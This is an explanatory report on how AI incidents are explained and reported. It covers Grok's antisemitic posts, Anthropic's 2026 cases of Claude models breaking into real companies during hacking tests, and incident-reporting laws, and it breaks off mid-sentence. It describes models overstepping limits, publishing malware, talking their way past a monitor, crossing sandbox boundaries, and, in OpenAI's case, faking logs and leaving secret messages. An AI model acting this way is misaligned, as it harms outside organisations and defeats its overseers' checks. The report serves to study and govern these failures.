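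On 14 May, Grok began to bring up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got an answer that never mentioned baseball. xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. In a statement quoted by Newsday (2025), the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its policies.

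xAI did not disclose the wording of the change or name the employee. Grok told users that its instructions were to accept the genocide claim as real, but chatbots often invent details about themselves. Some people suspected Musk, because someone had made the change at 3:15 in the morning in California. Gizmodo (2025) pointed out that he was travelling to Qatar, where it was early afternoon, but also that there was no proof against him and that staff could have acted on their own.

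The employee had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to prevent unreviewed changes and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. IT-Online reported that xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the public could comment on every change.

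### Grok's posts in July

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up" in anti-white activism. When a user asked which historical figure would be best at dealing with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News reported that Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified the person behind a troll account, but then went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

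Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, xAI apologised "for the horrific behavior that many experienced" (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*). The company now blamed a software update, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added old instructions to Grok's input. The update was active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

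xAI said it had run experiments to find out which of the old instructions did the damage. In the statement quoted by Willison, it named three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to engage users, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the conversation. The company said that the fault was independent of the language model underneath.

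### Whether the stated causes explain the behaviour

The May explanation fits the main symptom well. An instruction to give a set answer about South African politics would explain why Grok gave one when asked about baseball, and it is hard to think of another cause. But around the same time, Grok also said it was "skeptical" of the figure of about six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorised change also caused this.

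Anthropic's 2025 bugs also match much of what users described, but the postmortem doesn't explain why servers set up for long documents gave worse answers to short requests. Engineers suspected that the compiler bug had affected Sonnet 4 but couldn't reproduce it there. The postmortem also can't show that the three bugs caused every complaint, since people complain about chatbots in ordinary weeks too.

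xAI's July explanation leaves more unexplained. An instruction to match a user's tone might make a chatbot rude to rude people, but companies train their models to refuse to praise Hitler whatever tone a user takes. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, discussed possible causes in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. He thought a change in training was a likelier cause than the published line about political incorrectness. If one line in a prompt was all that had held back Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Messing was speaking before xAI disclosed the old instructions, and he didn't know what was in Grok's training data, so this was an informed guess.

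The company's experiments are evidence that the instructions mattered. They don't rule out the model's training as another cause, because the same instructions can affect different models differently. An operational failure gave Grok the old instructions, but its response to them was a values failure. To find out how much the training contributed, researchers could give the same instructions and X posts to Grok and to several other companies' models. If only Grok praised Hitler, the fault would depend at least partly on the model.

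### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's postmortem included code that reproduces parts of the compiler problem, so engineers with access to Google's AI chips could confirm that such a bug existed. They had no way to check how many requests had gone to the wrong servers. Explaining three bugs also could not prove that Anthropic never lowers quality to save money.

Regular outside tests could detect a decline, but they would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 questions before the drop and the same number after it. A user who has had a bad week with Claude has far less evidence. Even a large test would show only that quality had fallen, not the company's reasons.

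Because xAI publishes Grok's prompts, outsiders can do some checking. After the July posts, people noticed that xAI had deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder, The New York Times asked Grok the same questions as its prompts changed. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. These tests support xAI's claim that a few lines can greatly change what Grok posts. They also suggest that there are limits to what prompts can change and that much depends on training.

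Publishing a chatbot's prompt is a safeguard only if the published text includes everything the chatbot receives. According to xAI, the old instructions Grok received in July came from a separate piece of code, so someone reading the published prompt might not have seen them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* pointed out that outsiders know even less about how xAI trains the model. Outsiders also have only the company's word that the May change was unauthorised.

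### Fixes and repeat failures

Anthropic reversed the changes that had caused its 2025 bugs and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. These measures address the causes it gave, and none of the three bugs is among the causes in its 2026 report.

However, Anthropic again had difficulty detecting faults in March 2026, when users noticed a decline that its tests and its staff's own use of the product did not at first reproduce. This time the faults were in Claude Code, not the servers, so the new server tests may have worked as intended and still missed them. Some employees had also been using internal versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version, test every change to Claude Code's prompt more broadly, and release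 risky changes gradually.

xAI's May promises didn't prevent the July failure. Less than eight weeks after the company said that nobody would be able to change the prompt without review, a software update changed Grok's instructions anyway. The July statement doesn't say whether anyone had reviewed that update. It also doesn't say why the old instructions were still in the code, or how Grok had behaved when it last used them. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July but did not switch Grok off on X until 3:13 that afternoon, despite the promise of constant monitoring.

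After the July posts, xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system that had added them and promised better checks before release. This should keep those instructions from returning. However, The Decoder reported that the revised prompt still included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were backed by good evidence. That policy is reasonable for a chatbot that should state facts even when they offend people, but it does not make the model less likely to praise Hitler when its instructions encourage it to be provocative.

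Within days, xAI had to correct its newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to a company statement quoted by Willison. When they asked what it thought about a subject, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said in order to agree with them. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis". The Decoder reported that xAI also intended to change the model itself to stop it from looking up Musk's opinions. A new prompt can tell Grok to stop doing this, but it doesn't remove whatever Grok learned in training that led it to defer to its owner.

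## How Anthropic changed its explanation of its 2026 security incidents

When Claude's answers got worse in 2025, Anthropic traced the decline to faults outside the model. In July 2026, it gave a similar explanation for a much more serious failure, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that the models themselves had behaved badly.

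### Break-ins during security tests

The incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, which test how well a model can hack. The model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built these exercises for Anthropic. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

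On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden information, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and broke into its systems. It did this in four runs and got access to several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems ran the software, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model lost contact with its target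 and attacked an unrelated company instead. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

### Three explanations in six weeks

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is roughly a failure in the model's values.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents covered | Anthropic's explanation |
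|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Three | Mainly operational: the models took real systems for part of a simulation |
| 31 August | The same three, and a separate one in UK government tests | A failure of operational security and two alignment issues |
| 9 September | The first three and a fourth from January | A misconfiguration was the immediate cause, but it exposed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |

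The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had reported its incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain the incident. Some of AISI's prompts were faulty, but agents with correct instructions sometimes acted the same way, as Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) note in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of that summer's incidents.

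On 31 August, Anthropic named two alignment issues in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It called these findings preliminary and listed unanswered questions, such as whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from 9 September. By then, Anthropic had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and then broken into someone else's machine. The company searched about 481 million more records and found nothing else as serious. It now used the terms "biased reasoning", meaning interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and "recklessness", meaning continuing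 with a task even when this could do harm.

### What the models wrote and what they believed

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in two of the July incidents it repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic concluded in July that the models believed this, "arguably reasonably", and had therefore meant no harm to anyone real. This argument was weak where it inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote, because models don't always write down what influences their choices, and they can write justifications for things they were going to do anyway. In September, Anthropic admitted that it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

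Even taken at face value, the models' statements didn't always support the July explanation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was a real company, and carried on. Anthropic reported this in July and said the incident had the most serious impact of the three. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but later decided that the internet it could see was fake.

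Anthropic later found the same weakness in an automated monitor that reads records of Claude's work and flags dangerous behaviour. When the company ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described them as part of a simulation. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

### Replaying the incidents with changes

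To find out why the models had acted as they did, Anthropic's researchers took the record of an incident up to some point, changed something in it and had the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nothing was real, signs of the real internet should have made it hold back.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still went outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs. It dropped its original plan every time only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. The July explanation was therefore partly right, because certainty that the target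 was real did change what the model did, but a likelihood of harming real people was not enough to stop it.

The researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 was unable to recognise the real internet, which would make this a reliability failure. They showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident.

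This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because the copies saw the evidence without the instructions that ruled out internet access. Given those instructions, it was reasonable for the model to dismiss one sign that the internet was real, but not a long series of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. After one sign, it should still be about 97% sure that everything is simulated, but after five independent signs, it should be only about 29% sure.

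Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged for it to take part. It took some action against the company in about 69% of replays, and in 67% when the researchers added proof that the business had existed for years. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, nearly all of which involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 almost never checked whether it had permission, though it generally held back when told it did not.

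The replays also undermined the most encouraging part of the July account. Anthropic had cited its newest model, the research model, stopping on its own as a reason for "cautious optimism". When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have been about as likely as not to stop within 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

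### Questions and internal activations

In other replays, the researchers interrupted Mythos 5 and asked whether its actions might affect anyone real. Soon after it had decided to publish the software, it said they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer (27% against 13%). When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

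These answers contradict one another, so they can't all be honest reports of a stable belief. But they don't show which ones are, and Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the answer. A model interrupted and questioned may also respond to the questioning itself.

The weakest evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool turns them into short English descriptions. For 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's description indicated that they were real. The model may have had doubts it didn't write down, but the tool sometimes produces false descriptions. For about 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied any harm, the tool produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic pointed out that these phrases may only describe the text, since the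 model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic called the activation results inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic also relied on language models to grade most of the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Still, the new classification doesn't depend on knowing what Mythos 5 privately believed, because in the replays the model often continued after writing that the target might be real, and doing so shows too little concern for other people.

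### How much of the fault lay in the models

The misconfigured test does not seem to be the whole explanation, because other models behaved differently in it. Anthropic put eight other Claude models in Mythos 5's position just before it committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, most of the others in 53% to 67%, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, every time. But at the point where the research model attacked an unrelated company, Opus 5 almost never held back. A similar comparison could have shown how far Grok's training contributed to its antisemitic posts.

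Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a full simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly this time, that at least some of what it saw was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the percentages.

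Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it regretted its choice of which version to release. It had trained two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks that are impossible to finish legitimately and that reward the model for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found it much more usable, though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. In a later experiment, a version with more practice on impossible tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because most older Claude models scored even worse than the released Mythos 5.

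Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are on, but the company's own tests give some reason for doubt. In simulated programming tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of runs, and an older model, Sonnet 4.6, did so in 70%. No model could finish these tasks without crossing a boundary, and nobody knows how often users set tasks like that.

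In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The results depend heavily on the test, since Mythos 5.1 had not tried to cross the boundary in the programming tests. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier models that it was in a test. The test figures may not match its behaviour elsewhere, because a model might behave better if it thinks someone is watching, or worse if it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

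### The case for the July explanation

The misconfiguration was a cause of the incidents. In September, Anthropic still held that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet. The models' instructions contained false information and didn't state which systems were off limits.

Two of the models also had no way to quit. When the researchers told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always quit within a few steps of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. That is a good reason to blame Anthropic for some of what the model did next, but not all of it.

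Anthropic also published quickly, one week after starting its search. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. Waiting for the September analysis would have given other developers six weeks less to check their own tests.

The July post also disclosed the awkward facts, giving readers enough detail to question Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic wrote that there was no sharp line between operational and alignment failures, and it promised to update its account. It criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, whatever the model believed, and planned more training to address this.

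### The case against it

The need to publish quickly justifies an incomplete account, but not a reassuring diagnosis that the evidence can't yet support. Anthropic could have published just as quickly without choosing a cause. It knew what the models had done and that the connection had been open, but it didn't know why the models had carried on despite signs that the systems were real. It could have said so and given a date for its findings.

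Anthropic also resolved every uncertain point in its own favour. It called the models' mistaken belief arguably reasonable, treated one model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, and contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's. A company has a reason to prefer this reading, since people think better of a system that made an error than of one that made an objectionable choice. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, but when a company investigates itself, readers can't easily tell whether it chose an early guess honestly or because it was convenient.

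Anthropic published the promised update in new posts. Its 3 August update to the July post corrected only the name of an evaluation in the OpenAI incident. Forty-one days after publishing its original reasoning, Anthropic admitted in a long technical report that the reasoning had been too strong. Many people who read the July explanation in the news will not have seen this admission.

On balance, Anthropic was right to publish the facts in July, but it classified the incidents too soon. Its August post was a better model for an early report because it listed possible causes and the open questions that could still change the explanation.

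### Who acted and why

Lemieux and Abouzeid offer a way to avoid this mistake. They rate their confidence that an AI agent carried out an action separately from their confidence in why it did so. They allow high confidence in the reason only if a controlled comparison or independent confirmation supports it. They have high confidence about who acted in 13 of the 16 entries in their table of incidents and experiments, but high confidence about why in only one.

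For Anthropic's four incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence in the attribution as high and confidence in the causal explanation as "medium (revised)". They write, "Attribution never changed; only the causal explanation did." Records of Claude's actions showed from the start which model had broken into which system, but no record could show why in the same way. They treat a model's written reasoning like an offender's own account of a crime, which is worth studying but does not prove motive.

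They are equally careful with the September diagnosis, treating "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as names for patterns of behaviour, not as traits. Calling Mythos 5 reckless means that it kept going despite the risk of harm, which describes its conduct but doesn't explain it. The explanation could change again. On 10 September, Anthropic had to correct even basic facts in its new report, which had overstated how long the malicious software was available and how many systems the research model had entered.

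The two kinds of finding are also useful for different decisions. Knowing who acted was enough for Anthropic to stop its tests and warn the affected organisations, which it did before it had settled on a cause. The cause matters more to someone deciding whether to let the same model work unsupervised on her company's computers. A tendency to explain away warnings is much more relevant to her decision than an open connection in somebody else's test.

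### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, gave METR access to records from outside the incident period, and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees now had access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR could publish its findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

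By early December 2026, METR had apparently not published this review. It had published two other reports on Anthropic that are easy to confuse with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that Anthropic had written in August, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express pointed out in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR's investigation of the incidents is separate.

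In the November report, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. The incident review may face the same limit, since an explanation of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did would probably draw on details of its training, which competitors would also like to see.

Until the review appears, the September diagnosis is Anthropic's own. The company has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can read what the model wrote and did. They can't repeat the analysis of its activations, which requires access to the model.

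### Reactions to the revision

In July, Good Morning America repeated Anthropic's explanation, largely in the company's own words. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out" of their test environment, although Anthropic had described an open connection. Willison (2026) considered the incidents less impressive than OpenAI's but called them "something of a pattern".

The September report also produced conflicting coverage. Gooding (2026) put the new causes in the headline of *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack*, published by Socket, a security company whose customers include Anthropic. An Italian site described the report as a correction in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause "was not a model deciding to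 break out" and quoted the sentence about the misconfiguration. That claim is literally true, because the models had nothing to break out of, but the article repeats the part of the explanation that had changed least.

None of these articles and reports measured whether the revision affected anyone's trust. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that nobody asked the public or the people affected by that summer's incidents how they judged the agents' conduct. Opinion polls from the autumn can't separate the revision's effect from the effects of other news.

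The September findings are a reason to trust Mythos 5 less, but publishing them may have made Anthropic seem more honest, much as the chatbot Drew kept more trust by correcting its own mistake. People who remembered the July explanation might instead conclude that the company had played down the problem until it no longer could. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the July explanation, the September one or both in order, and then asking how much they trust Claude and how much they trust Anthropic. If people who read both trusted Anthropic less than those who read only the September explanation, reading the July explanation first would have reduced their trust.

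## What reporting rules and incident databases ask for

Anthropic decided for itself when to disclose its 2026 incidents and how to classify them. Laws in the European Union, California and New York limit that freedom for the most serious failures, and public databases record failures whether or not the developer reports them.

Some of these schemes sort failures by harm, others by cause, and others by what the model did. Suppose the booking assistant costs the traveller $80 by passing over the best flight to earn a commission. A scheme based on harm would treat this the same as a misread date that costs her $80. A scheme based on cause would group it with other failures that result from a company's business arrangements, and one based on behaviour would group it with other cases in which a system puts its owner's interests above the user's. If she knew only the harm, she couldn't tell whether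 to check the dates next time or compare prices elsewhere.

### Laws based on harm

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but not near misses. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

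A rule based on harm can cover a values failure without proof of motive. A hiring tool that illegally rejected women could breach fundamental rights whether the cause was biased training data or a software fault. The booking assistant's commission probably would not qualify, because an overpriced ticket is not serious harm.

The EU also has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the code's third draft committed signatories to describing the chain of events behind a serious incident and analysing the root cause. At that point, the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to use.

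California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, targets much larger harms. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
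- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

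New York's RAISE Act defines an incident the same way as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) noted that an earlier version, from December 2025, also required a report when a developer reasonably believed that an incident had happened, whereas California's law requires one only for definite incidents. Such a rule could require a report while the developer is still investigating, but only if the developer suspects one of the four kinds of incident on California's list.

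| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other harm |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California's SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
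| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

### Deception of the developer

The deception category is the only one in SB 53 that doesn't require actual harm, and it comes closest to describing a values failure. But it applies only to deception of the developer, so it would not cover a chatbot that secretly manipulated its users, like the one Smith and colleagues built for their experiment. The category also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

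The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of this definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the incident may have met each part of the definition but did not clearly meet all of them. OpenAI's agents got around the company's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking skills, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion probably didn't apply. The hardest part to establish was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

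A state official told California legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). Later that month, METR published findings that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthened the case that they had deceived OpenAI. But OpenAI had disclosed its part in the hack more than a month earlier, and any report would have been due within 15 days of discovery.

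Arnold and Llerena object that under these laws a developer needs to know whether its model deceived anyone before it can tell whether it must report, even though incident reports are supposed to produce that information. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, of advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, and of failures in a company's own security. Because the existing laws require so little detail, they think legislators could widen the criteria without imposing a heavy burden.

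OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check because the reports are confidential.

### What the public can see

A report under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies as reportable, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model used inside the company. The report doesn't have to give a cause. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

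California exempts these reports from its public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals once a year, leaving out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger public safety. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Anonymous totals may encourage developers to report, but they don't help users choose between products. If California announced that models had deceived their developers three times in a year, users would have reason to trust every frontier developer a little less, including those with no incidents. Through the same spillover, a company's rivals bear some of the damage from its failure. Arnold and Llerena favour allowing anonymous reports in some cases, so that governments don't punish companies for looking for problems.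 Anonymity makes sense for minor findings from internal tests, but not for an incident that has already affected outsiders.

New York requires the same four items in a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* said the earlier version agreed by legislators would bring wider access to incident reports than in California and an annual report on AI safety. Arnold and Llerena explain that EU authorities can share companies' information with governments outside the EU only under confidentiality agreements.

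### Public databases and their categories

Public databases cover a much wider range of failures, but depend mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions. The AI Incident Database collects events in which AI was involved in "alleged harm or near harm". The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if harm has happened, including harm to health, infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

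The AI Incident Database offers several ways to classify an incident because its founder thought reasonable people could disagree about the right category. A framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts incidents by harm, separating tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm. Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault caused the problem. Editors can mark its labels as "known" or "potential", so they can record a suspected cause without presenting it as fact. Nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

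The AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a causal taxonomy based on whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the result was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. The taxonomy was designed for risks, but MIT also uses it to classify incidents.

These questions can distinguish some of the booking assistant's failures. A misread date is an unintentional failure by an AI system. If the company signed a commission contract and told the assistant to favour one airline, people caused the result intentionally. But the taxonomy has no obvious answer if training gave the assistant a preference that nobody chose, because the assistant then favours the airline consistently, as if on purpose.

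News reports seldom contain enough evidence to answer even simple questions about causes. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The AI Incident Database attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", which roughly means unrepresentative training data. Better records might have shown a more precise cause, such as poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

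Researchers sometimes add causes to the AI Incident Database years later. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out the workplace incidents from 1,256 in the database. For each task, they had the model judge from news reports whether the AI had a trait that workers didn't want, such as being too imaginative, and whether the incident would still have happened without it. They attribute 83% of the workplace incidents they analysed to "misalignment".

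De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call a system misaligned if its traits differ from those workers prefer for the task. A tool that is too basic therefore counts, so the 83% figure doesn't mean that most AI failures at work are values failures. OpenAI uses the same word for agents that take actions their users didn't intend. The 83% also depends on a language model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, whereas Anthropic's researchers could replay their incidents with the suspected cause removed.

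### Near misses, repeats and inconsistent labels

Reporting schemes differ on whether a failure that did no harm counts as an incident. In the UK government tests of July 2026, AI agents created fake identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the attempt did no harm only because the programmer refused. The AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm. The OECD would probably call it a hazard, and it would not be a serious incident under the EU's AI Act.

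The programmer's refusal to accept the code makes almost no difference to someone deciding whether to trust an agent, because the agent would have done the same thing if he had accepted it. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect near misses for this reason, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting them in AI. Including near misses would give authorities more reports to read, and a developer could hide a serious case among hundreds of trivial ones.

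Repeats are just as hard to count. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Lemieux and Abouzeid count a coordinated group as one incident, and they don't separately count repetitions of the same act within an incident. This keeps one faulty test from dominating the statistics, but it hides how persistent a fault is. A database could avoid this by giving both numbers, for example one incident and about 700 agents.

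Counting incidents is even harder when one model causes small harms to many people. If a chatbot gives slightly bad financial advice in a million conversations, that could count as a million incidents, one, or none. Sidhu and colleagues cite an argument for reporting minor incidents too, because harms that look insignificant individually can add up to severe harm.

Even basic facts such as dates can be ambiguous. The European Commission's reporting template includes an end date for each incident but doesn't define it. Sidhu and colleagues note that it could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a medicine, those dates could be months apart.

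Classification can also hide differences that matter for preventing the next failure. Ezell and colleagues describe an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025) of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. The vehicle had to detect unexpected braking in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other. A database might record both as injury-causing collisions with the same broad technical cause, but the faults may need different repairs.

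### Records that could establish a cause

Failures of AI agents are especially difficult to investigate because they may come from the model, its instructions or the websites and programs it uses. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the training data and the developer's standing instructions. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's comments about South Africa both fall into this category. Contextual factors include unclear tasks, excessive access to tools and misleading web pages. Cognitive errors, a term that doesn't imply a human-like mind, are observable mistakes in how an agent notices information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries one out.

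Investigators need several kinds of records to tell these causes apart:

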